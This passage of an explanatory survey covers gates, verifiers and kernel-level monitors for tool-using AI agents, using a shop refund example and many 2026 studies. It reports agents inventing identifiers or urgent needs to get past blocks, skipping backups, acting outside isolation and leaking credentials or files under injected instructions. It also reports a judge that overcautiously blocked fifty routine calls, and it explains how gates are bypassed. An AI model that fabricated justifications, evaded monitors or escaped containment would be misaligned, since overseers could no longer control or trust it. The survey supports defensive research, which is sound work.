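Better information has improved these classifiers too. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, keeping the same agent and approver model. On the tasks with hidden damage, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

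### A verifier for agents that use a screen

Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. An action such as "click Save" may be right on one screen and wrong on another, for example if an unexpected dialog has opened. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns recurring office tasks into programs and checks each step that would change something before it runs. A verifier model receives the task, the screen, the proposed action, its purpose and the earlier steps, and answers yes or no. The system blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold chosen on a calibration set.

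They tested two open-weight models with the same threshold of 0.78. To measure misses, they ran correct programs from unexpected starting screens, which produced 24 actions that the verifier should have blocked:

| Model | Wrong actions allowed | Correct runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | At most 8.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 of 24 (25.0%) | 9.4% to 25.0%, depending on the setting |

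The two columns use different units. A run counts as wrongly blocked if the verifier stops even one of its correct steps, so the false-block rate per action is lower. The results also don't show which model is the better judge. The second may be stricter at the same threshold, and the first might match it with a lower threshold. Comparing them fairly would require both models' curves across thresholds and many more than 24 wrong actions.

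Each model took about 1.5 seconds for a typical check, which is acceptable before a payment. But a check that lets through at least a quarter of the wrong actions shouldn't be the only protection before an irreversible one.

### When to use a narrower exact rule

Ray recommends exact checks wherever a program can establish the facts, and judges only for the rest. A shop can sometimes avoid needing a judge by replacing a vague rule with a stricter one that a program can check. For R4, it could require refund notices to use a template such as "We have refunded [amount] for order [number]." A program would fill in both fields from the order and send the notice to the address on file for the customer who placed it. If the order record is correct, the notice can't reveal another customer's data.

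The shop can compare this rule with a judge on the same two measures. The rule's miss rate is zero if the records and the template are sound, and its false-block rate is the share of legitimate emails that don't fit the template. The shop can estimate that share from last month's emails before it changes anything. If the template fits nearly all of them, the shop may not need a judge.

Otherwise, the shop can automatically release emails that fit the template and send only the rest to a judge. If nine in ten fit, the judge evaluates only five emails in a run of 50. Suppose the judge misses 2% of violations and its errors are independent. Even if all five emails are violations, the probability that it misses at least one is under 10%, compared with 64% when it has to evaluate 50 violating emails.

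The replacement must guarantee that the original rule is met, though. Searching a draft for other customers' names doesn't guarantee it, so the search is another fallible judge, and the shop would have to measure its miss rate. Coding agents have a similar problem with rules that allow actions. Anthropic found that many users had allowed every command that starts with "python", and Trębacz and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's staff had done the same. A program can check a command's first word perfectly, but it can tell almost nothing from that word about what the command will do. Auto mode therefore ignores such rules.

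An exact check can also settle part of a question and leave the rest to the judge. Before code leaves the user's computer, auto mode now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved work, auto mode checks whether there is any.

Some emails will still need a judge, such as an individual reply to a complaint about a neighbor's parcel. The shop could set a low threshold for these and have a person read the drafts the model flags. To give that person a better chance than the testers had, the shop should keep the number of flagged drafts small and show the suspicious sentence next to the customer record it may reveal. The shop would also have to measure the miss rate of this arrangement, for example by occasionally inserting a draft known to violate R4.

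## What agents do after an action is blocked

A gate's error rates are usually measured on a fixed set of actions, often ones that agents proposed while no gate was running. When a gate in use blocks an email that mentions a neighbor's return, the agent may ask the customer a question, give up, or reword the email but keep the same information. The fixed set doesn't include these reactions, so the error rates can't show how many violations the gate will prevent or how many customers will go without help.

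### Two agents with identical records

Ray proves this with a pair of hypothetical systems. In a version for the shop, agents A and B each draft an email that has a 10% chance of violating R4, and the judge gives every draft the same score. If that email is sent, the next one is always harmless, so without a gate A and B leave identical records. They differ only after a block, when A's next email is still harmless but B's has a 50% chance of violating R4.

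Suppose the shop tolerates no violations. The judge can't tell the drafts apart, so the gate has to block the first email from either agent, and 90% of the time that email is harmless. It can then allow A's next email but must also block B's. On average, the gate blocks 0.9 harmless emails per session with A and 1.4 with B. The shop couldn't learn which agent it has from any analysis of sessions without a gate.

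Another of Ray's models shows how misleading a recorded score can be. In this model, 40% of first proposals get a high risk score, and 80% of those are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. Without a gate, the risk of a violation is therefore 44%. If we count only first proposals, a gate that blocks high scores cuts this to 12%. The real risk with the gate is 36%, because the agent proposes something else after each block. These new proposals always get a low score, so the gate lets them through, and 60% of them are violations.

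A gate that records what it has blocked can keep the risk at 5% while blocking fewer compliant proposals, an average of 0.55 per session compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number. After blocking a call for a high score, the gate should therefore be more likely to block the agent's next call, even if that call looks harmless.

### Rerunning the agent with the gate in place

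Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo's tasks and hidden attacks, with and without a gate. The gates used models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters as judges:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge, strict threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

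The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks because it blocked nearly every call. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant. Its judge had separated violations from compliant calls almost perfectly in Ray's test on 60 fixed tool calls, but that result clearly didn't carry over to the gate, which was run on different tasks with a different threshold.

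In a further rerun, Ray compared 389 pairs of episodes, matched by task and attack. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, 29 succeeded only when it was off, and 22 only when it was on. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate on as proof that blocking diverted the agent into a different failure. That probably explains some of them, but the agent's behavior also varied by chance. Without any gate, attacks on these 389 episodes succeeded 45 times in one run and 38 times in another. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would have shown how many outcomes change by chance alone.

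### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that blocking doesn't help. It reports 2,970 episodes of tau-bench's airline and shop tasks, run with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest of three setups, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed call. In one of these, its instructions included the policy's rules. After a rejection, the agent received the verifier's criticism and tried again.

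At best, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and the setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as those without one. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't recover after a verifier rejects a proposal. Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe ways to proceed, though they note that it comes from a single study.

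Neither explanation fits the comparison with unprotected agents:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

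Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. The agents also recovered from rejections about as well as one could expect. They completed 18.7% of tasks in episodes with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% in episodes with neither.

Safe-completion rates were low mainly because the models invented identifiers. According to the researchers' audit, GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7% of its shop episodes. In one, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, got into an account and completed the task. A verifier would probably have approved this search, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. When this model's verifier had the policy, fewer than half of the shop episodes contained any rejection or tool error, so the 94.1% can't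 cover most of the invented identifiers.

The setup also carried out the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, which would be indefensible for an irreversible action. But this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and counting all 28 as failures would remove just one success.

The study is good evidence that a small model checking its own work is expensive and misses common violations, but it provides much less evidence about how agents react to a correct block. Sah and colleagues suggest an exact check that would address the main problem by rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result, but they didn't test it.

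### Exact gates on tools that accept forbidden calls

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested exact checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools accept forbidden calls. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even one that the policy says the customer can't cancel, and returns no error. In 78% of the failures the researchers observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting a problem.

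Four short programs served as gates, reading the database before a call could change it. One checks whether the airline's policy permits a cancellation, given the fare, the time of booking, any insurance and whether the customer has already flown. With these gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A replication with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent got right five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on new ones.

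The gates varied widely in precision. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which belonged to the correct solution. The baggage-change gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were correct, so its precision was 5%. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. When they removed gates one at a time from a set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. The drop was just 2 points, so that gate's exact share of the improvement is uncertain.

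The cancellation gate worked especially well on a task in which a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking and ignores what the customer says, so agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Agents without them did so in at most one of 16. On another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs.

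The result for the stronger GPT-5.2 is less certain. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated the result. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs and worsened its performance on three tasks.

Reddy and colleagues tried gates in two settings where they expected little benefit. In the first, τ²-bench's shop tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Adding the gate lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks, but the drop was within the range of chance and largely due to a bug that blocked corrected calls. The second was BFCL, a tool-use benchmark where bad calls generally return errors. The gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks. A company that controls the tool should probably put the check in the tool instead of in a gate.

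### Why the studies disagree

The studies define success differently. Reddy and colleagues scored only the final state of the database, so their 42.0% may include runs that broke a rule along the way. It isn't comparable with the figure of under 5%, which excludes such runs.

The violations also had different consequences. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so blocking it keeps success possible. If the customer isn't entitled to anything, the database is already in the correct final state, and the agent doesn't have to recover from the block. An invented identifier, however, can still lead to the correct final state. Blocking it forces the agent to reach that state without making up the identifier, which may well lower the success rate while making the agent safer.

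A gate's effect on task success also depends on how often agents attempt damaging calls. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested an exact gate with five Qwen models on τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecom tasks. Without the gate, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database in 1,390 episodes. The gate therefore had little chance to improve success, and a version that refused calls without giving a reason lowered it from 72.7% to 68.9%. Agent-C, which also uses exact rules, achieved small gains on tau-bench, a result between this one and Reddy and colleagues'.

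A gate can also reduce task completion far more than this if its policy forbids actions users need. On a benchmark of attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. For telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

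### Giving reasons and alternatives

An agent that is refused without explanation often tries again. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", the five models' blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall success was 70.9%, no longer significantly below the rate without a gate, but the improvement over unexplained refusals could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues' gates also gave reasons, so some of their gain may come from the explanations rather than the blocks.

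Telling an agent why its action was blocked can lead it to invent facts to get the action approved. In the tests for *MENTOR*, a travel policy allowed business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. When the booking tool rejected a request and mentioned this condition, agents often made up an urgent need and tried again. Similarly, an agent told that "refunds over 50 euros require a fault report" may make up a fault report. The gate should therefore check for evidence that the agent can't write itself. In LEANGUARD, a customer's confirmation counts only for the exact call that the customer approved, and only once.

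MENTOR instead suggests a call that the rules allow, in this case the same flight in economy. AgentSpec, which only blocked the business-class booking, left 5 of 20 runs without any flight. With MENTOR, the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 55% to 64%. These gains can't be attributed entirely to the suggestions, because MENTOR also stops agents from ending a task with steps unfinished.

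When a rule is exact, a program can sometimes calculate a permitted alternative. For example, if the agent proposes a second refund of 50 euros, the program can calculate that R1 still allows 30. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as the wrong payment method for a refund. In 88 cases, their program found a correction and proved that it complied, typically in 2 milliseconds. They haven't yet given these corrections to a working agent.

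Offering such a correction is safer than carrying it out automatically. A refund of 30 euros satisfies R1, but the customer may have wanted an exchange if the full 50 wasn't available.

### Retries and escalation

Unlimited retries waste time but can't get a forbidden call through an exact gate, whereas each retry gives a fallible judge another chance to miss the violation. If the judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that rewrites a forbidden email up to ten times has about a 40% chance of getting one past it. Feedback may raise that chance by revealing which wording to avoid. Calibration on past violations doesn't cover emails rewritten in this way.

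A low limit on retries prevents few successful ones. In Sah and colleagues' data, more than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the verifier accepted. In the 28 episodes with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so the agent was probably stuck. The limit should apply to all attempts to achieve the same result, such as refunding one order. If it applied only to identical calls, the agent could reset the count by changing the amount by a cent.

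How the system responds at the limit matters more than where the limit is set. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, with the full history and all the feedback so far. The reviewer then sees a few well-documented cases instead of a stream of routine prompts. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands when they reviewed such a stream.

The gate also has to check every revised call. In the system that *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes, an agent that receives a warning must either refuse the task or propose a new call, which goes through the check again. In *AgentVisor* (2026), the agent gets a detailed explanation, revises the call once and executes it without another check. That may be acceptable for a web search, but a revised payment can be as wrong as the original.

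### When the gate itself fails

A gate will sometimes crash, time out or lack the data it needs. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets the call go ahead, while one that fails closed blocks it. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate calls. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but in the shop a database outage would turn off the limit on refunds.

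LEANGUARD fails closed, meaning it allows a call only if every relevant part of the rule can be evaluated without an error. Rules that contain a "not" need some care. Suppose the shop refunds an order only if it is not under a fraud check. If the fraud field is missing, a carelessly written program will find no fraud check and allow the refund. LEANGUARD treats the missing field as an error and blocks the refund.

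Failing closed can also block legitimate actions. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on τ²-bench, 72 had no apparent rule violation and were stopped because the software that gathers the evidence had failed. A false-block rate like this is usually acceptable for irreversible actions. While the gate is down, the shop could let the agent read orders but hold all account deletions. Holding refunds is riskier because missing a refund deadline is itself a violation, so the shop should alert someone while there is still time to pay by hand.

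The same choice arises when a protective step outside the gate fails, such as a backup before a deletion. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes respond by skipping the protection and finishing the task. The gate should therefore require proof that the backup exists, rather than a record that the agent tried to make one.

A gate can also block calls wrongly without raising an error. In MENTOR's tests, a rival system that uses a model as its judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, though the policy required this only for changes to a booking, and the agent could not get past the block. This kind of failure can be found in the logs, where one rule repeatedly blocks the same session. The shop could have a person review those sessions and a random sample of other blocked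 calls, which would also reveal a gate with a precision of 5%.

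## Actions that never reach the gate

A gate that fails closed blocks any call it can't evaluate, but it can't stop a call that bypasses it. All the guarantees so far assume that every consequential action reaches the gate. Mohammadi and colleagues state this assumption for Atomix, which can hold back an email only if the call goes through one of its adapters.

Suppose a share u of violating actions bypass the gate, and the gate misses a share β of the rest. The overall miss rate is

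u + (1 − u)β.

If u is 10% and β is 5%, this comes to 14.5%, and a perfect judge would lower it only to 10%. Tests that feed actions directly to a gate can't measure u. The shop could look for bypasses by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the gate's log, but it would find them only after the money had moved.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a name for a gate that nothing can bypass. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write programs to steal secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It must meet three requirements:

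- It always runs, whatever route a program takes.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson described a Honeywell computer that failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze, and testers had broken into it several times.

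Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the first requirement complete mediation and said it covers startup, recovery and maintenance. Claude Code once failed to meet this requirement at startup. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could run code before the user agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed this by having the program read the settings only after the user agrees.

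Complete mediation also means checking an action again when the agent repeats it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and uploads it again with exactly the same command. A gate that reused its first approval would release the inventory.

A rule in the prompt can't meet the second requirement, resistance to tampering, because untrusted text in the same input can override it, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate that runs as a separate process between the model and its tools, so the agent can't edit the rules. The agent can still bypass this gate if it has another route to those tools.

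A gate can also be hard to modify but grant exceptions too easily. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can cause this process to run a command outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, no component was authorized to grant exceptions.

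The third requirement rules out using a language model as the whole gate, since nobody can analyze its behavior completely. *Agenra* (2026) puts the decisions in a small core whose properties are proved in Lean. Users must still trust the code that passes calls to the core, the behavior of outside tools, and the people who approve requests. Failures often occur in the surrounding code. Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software held up in its products, while components it built itself failed.

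### One script and five places to check it

Suppose the shop lets its agent run commands as well as call the four tools. The agent runs a month-end script with a single command. The script deletes a file of old invoices and asks the payment service to refund 30 euros on order 1041. The shop could put a gate in any of five places:

| Place | What the gate can read | What meaning it loses | What bypasses it |
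|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The command, and the script if the model has just written it | What the script will do with the files and settings it finds | Everything that happens once the script starts |
| Tool wrapper | The name of the tool, its arguments and the session so far | Whether "run this script" includes a refund | The deletion and the refund inside the script |
| Operating system | The path of the deleted file and a connection to the payment service | Which order the refund is for, and why | Changes inside the payment service |
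| Network | The destination, and the order and amount if it can decrypt the request | Whether anyone checked the customer's identity | The deletion of the local file |
| Payment service | The order, the amount and the credential | Which agent sent the request, and on whose behalf | The deletion, and requests to other services |

If the agent had called the refund tool, the tool wrapper would have been the best place for the check, because it would have received the order and the amount as separate values and could have searched the trace for the identity check. A command that runs a script gives the same wrapper almost no information.

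Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, avoids this problem by first running each command on a copy of the files, as Cordon does. It also traces the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds its outgoing network requests. In the example, Tether would detect the deletion before the real file was deleted. It would also stop the request to the payment service, but it couldn't yet read the amount, because it decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services.

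System calls show that a program read a file but not what it did with the contents. If a script reads a confidential file and then writes a report, Tether treats the report as containing confidential data. This avoids missed transfers but causes false alarms. For example, a search through all files also opens the confidential ones, so Tether restricts what the agent may do next.

On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones, and missed the attacks hidden inside scripts. These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and Sistla and colleagues had refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks. Tether's result is therefore good evidence that tracing scripts works, but a poor estimate of u for an agent that also uses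 databases and background programs.

A network gate that checks only the destination permits every action available there. Anthropic let Cowork connect to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Someone showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The gate let the upload through because the destination was on its list. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the current session's credential. This check runs on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

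The payment service can enforce R1 for every request, including those from scripts and employees, because it stores the sum paid and all the refunds so far. But it has no record of the shop's identity checks, so it can't enforce R2 unless the shop sends proof of the check with the request.

### Isolating the agent doesn't settle what to allow

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) puts the gate at the edge of a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent runs. Tool calls and scripts have to leave through the same file and network channels, so the gate works the same way whichever one caused an effect. It guarantees that every outgoing effect passes through it, that no effect becomes irreversible before the gate releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even for a hostile agent, provided there is no other way out of the virtual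 machine. That condition is hard to ensure. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents in an evaluation had acted outside the environment that was supposed to isolate them.

Even when every action passes through the gate, the gate must decide which effects to release. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can stay within the access its user gave it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. At the edge of the virtual machine, the gate's rules can refer only to paths, destinations and data, so it supports fewer rules than a gate with information about the tools. Kairos refers unclear cases to a language model or a person, either of which can be wrong.

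With this arrangement, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.7% of the time instead of 47.0%, with no loss of ordinary tasks. But AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues had to give Kairos named tool calls instead of real file and network operations. The test shows their decision procedure works well, but it doesn't measure how much harder the decisions become when the gate isn't given the tool's name.

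### ActPlane: enforcing rules in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. Each rule specifies a source, an operation and a response. For example, a rule can forbid an agent from saving a new version of its code unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

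ActPlane attaches labels to programs, files and network addresses, and passes them on as data moves. A program that reads a file of passwords receives that file's label, and so does anything the program writes. If a rule forbids sending data with this label to the internet, the kernel refuses the connection, whether the agent makes it directly or through a script it wrote an hour earlier.

A rule can respond in three ways. "Notify" sends the agent advice, "block" refuses the operation before it happens, and "kill" ends the program after the operation. Only "block" is suitable for the script that deletes the invoices, because "kill" would stop the script only after the file was gone.

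Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three gates that judge prompts or tool calls, using 114 runs in which a coding agent broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three gates detected 34% to 40%. When a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden step, the gates caught almost none. Many of ActPlane's failures came from errors in a model's translation of the rules, which was sometimes too narrow. After the model revised its translation once, ActPlane detected 94.7% of the violations, but this test used the same runs that had exposed the errors.

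Checking in the kernel also adds little overhead. It slowed a replay of agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. The code users must trust includes about 1,800 lines in the kernel, which people could realistically review, but it also relies on the rest of the Linux kernel, which is far larger.

### The 28 unsafe outcomes that remained

For a broader test, Zheng and colleagues used 361 workplace tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as disclosing passwords or altering financial records. Before each task, a model wrote rules for it from its description. With ActPlane, the number of tasks in which the agent did the unsafe thing fell from 106 to 28, a 74% reduction. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without it.

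The task description usually stated the danger, which gave the model writing the rules a considerable advantage. It would have had less information if the instruction had been hidden in an email that the agent opened later. Even so, for 58 of the tasks, it found nothing in the description that the operating system could observe, so it wrote no rules for them.

Zheng and colleagues sort the remaining 28 outcomes into three categories, without giving the number in each:

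- The harm was in a message, such as a harmful answer in a chat.
- The agent wrote harmful content into a file that it was allowed to write.
- The change happened inside another service, such as an upload or an altered database record.

More checks in the kernel wouldn't help with the first two categories. The kernel can detect that a program wrote 2,000 characters to a file, but whether they are harmful depends on their meaning. R4 also depends on meaning. The kernel would detect a connection to the same mail server whether or not an email revealed a neighbor's return, so the shop would still need a judge or a fixed template.

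In the third category, a program could often have tested the rule, but the gate was in the wrong place. When the refund agent deletes an account, the computer it runs on only sends a request to the database. A gate inside the database can check R5 exactly, while ActPlane would have to interpret the database's language. Zheng and colleagues suggest extending ActPlane this way, but every service would need its own extension.

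The 28 cases show that a gate can check every operation submitted to it and still not cover every consequence. The kernel is well suited to enforcing rules like "never delete files in this folder", but not rules like "never refund more than the sum paid".

### Taking away the means

A monitor has to recognize a forbidden action in whatever form it comes, but if the agent has no credential for the action, the attempt fails even when the monitor misses it. Withholding credentials follows what Saltzer and Schroeder call the principle of least privilege, which says that every program should have only the access it needs for its job. They define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder may use a particular object. An agent without the ticket is refused whether it uses a tool, a script or a method that nobody thought of.

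This is the capability-bound level of assurance described earlier, which PocketOS lacked. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A judge that compares actions with the user's wishes had little basis for blocking this, since the request came from the user. Keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have prevented every leak.

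Restricting credentials can also stop actions from bypassing a gate that can interpret tool calls. Suppose the shop takes the payment credential away from the agent and gives it to the refund tool's wrapper. The month-end script can still contact the payment service, but the service rejects its request. The only way left to issue a refund is through the wrapper, where the gate can check R1 and R2. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this design to cloud services. Agents hold no lasting permissions, and every interface that can change something rejects credentials other than the broker's.

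Withholding a credential can block all refunds, or those above a fixed amount if the payment service supports such limits, but it can't block only those issued before an identity check. Permissions may also be weaker than their names suggest. For example, Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting, yet an agent might still be able to destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

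### When the job itself needs broad authority

Least privilege works best when someone can list what a job requires. The refund agent uses four tools, and the shop could reasonably leave one of them, account deletion, to staff. But an agent asked to find out why the shop's website is down may need to read any log, restart any service or change any setting, and nobody knows which until the agent has found the cause.

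Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. More access increases the potential damage, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Hempel and colleagues measured how much stricter limits can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. When Kairos refused everything that its written policy didn't clearly permit, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 85.1% when a model could approve the unclear cases. Even with those approvals, the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks while under attack on an open-ended benchmark, where it discovers the necessary steps as it works, compared with 55.5% for an agent without protection.

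The shop can reduce the risk by granting authority for a short time and a narrow purpose. An agent repairing the website could be allowed to restart one service for ten minutes, after explaining why it needs to. But a fallible judge has to assess that explanation, and so is again deciding whether to allow an action that may be irreversible. For the most damaging permissions, such as deleting the production database and its backups, the shop should probably accept the delay and have a person do the work.

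An agent can also gain authority through other agents. Suppose the refund agent can't delete accounts but can send messages to a maintenance agent that can. If it asks the maintenance agent to "clean up" account 552, that agent may delete the account with a valid credential, and neither agent will have exceeded its own permissions. ActPlane's rules extend to any program that the refund agent starts, but not to a maintenance agent that was already running on another machine.

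Anthropic warns that this gets worse if agents trust each other's messages more than they trust outside text, because an attacker who has misled one agent can then use it to direct the others. The maintenance agent's gate should therefore check who originally asked for the deletion, and allow it only if both that person and the maintenance agent are authorized. This requires a reliable record of the original requester that every agent passes on and none can alter. It also requires deciding whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, which Anthropic has not yet settled.

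## Effects that no monitor observes

A refund request can satisfy every rule at the gate and still leave the shop unable to tell whether it has paid the customer. Suppose the shop owes a customer 30 euros for a damaged item on an 80-euro order. The agent sends the request to the payment company, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The company may have made the refund, or it may never have received the request. If the agent tries again, the customer may get 60 euros. R1 allows this because 60 is less than 80. The shop needs a stricter postcondition requiring the total refunded on the order to rise by exactly 30 euros.

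### Two situations that look the same

Let w stand for a situation, meaning everything that has happened so far, and obs(w) for the part of it that the gate can read. The gate is then a function g that turns obs(w) into a decision. Suppose that the proposed action would violate a rule in situation v and comply with it in situation c, and that

obs(v) = obs(c).

It follows that g(obs(v)) = g(obs(c)), so the gate either allows the action in both cases and misses the violation in v, or blocks it in both and stops a compliant action in c. A smarter model with the same information would also make one of these errors.

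Blocking at random doesn't help either. If the gate blocks with probability b whenever it reads this observation, its miss rate in v is 1 − b and its false-block rate in c is b. The two rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The missing fact already exists, but the gate has no access to it, whereas in Ray's theorem about irreversible actions the missing fact is about the future.

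The same limit applies to a monitor that only raises an alarm afterwards. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that a monitor can detect every fault within D steps, without false alarms, if and only if no faulty run still looks to it like a fault-free run D steps after the fault. Otherwise, the monitor would have to raise an alarm for one run but not for another that looks the same.

A new observation can distinguish the situations, or an assumption can rule one of them out. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second approach. A rule forbids event b during the first 20 time units, but the monitor can observe only event a. The assumption is that b never happens in the first time unit or within ten units after an a. If a occurs at time 0, again between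 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16, those ten-unit periods cover everything up to time 20, so the monitor can report at time 16 that the system satisfies the rule.

That verdict is reliable only if the assumption is true. Cimatti and colleagues' monitor returns the verdict "out of model" when observations contradict its assumptions. But if b happens unobserved and nothing the monitor does observe contradicts those assumptions, it will still report compliance.

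### The reply and the effect

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) distinguish the reply an agent receives from the effect its call has on the world in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. The reply may not match the effect. A request can time out after the receiver has acted on it, or a tool can report success after completing only part of a job. A change can also take effect before it appears in the records the agent reads.

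After the timeout, the obvious next step is to look up the refunds on the order. Suppose the list is empty. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that an empty result like this fits three situations. The best response depends on the idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver carries out repeated copies only once. For the refund, the number of payments the customer ends up with is:

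| What happened to the first request | No retry | Retry with a new key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and can't take effect later | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The payment company is still processing it | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It went through, but the list is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

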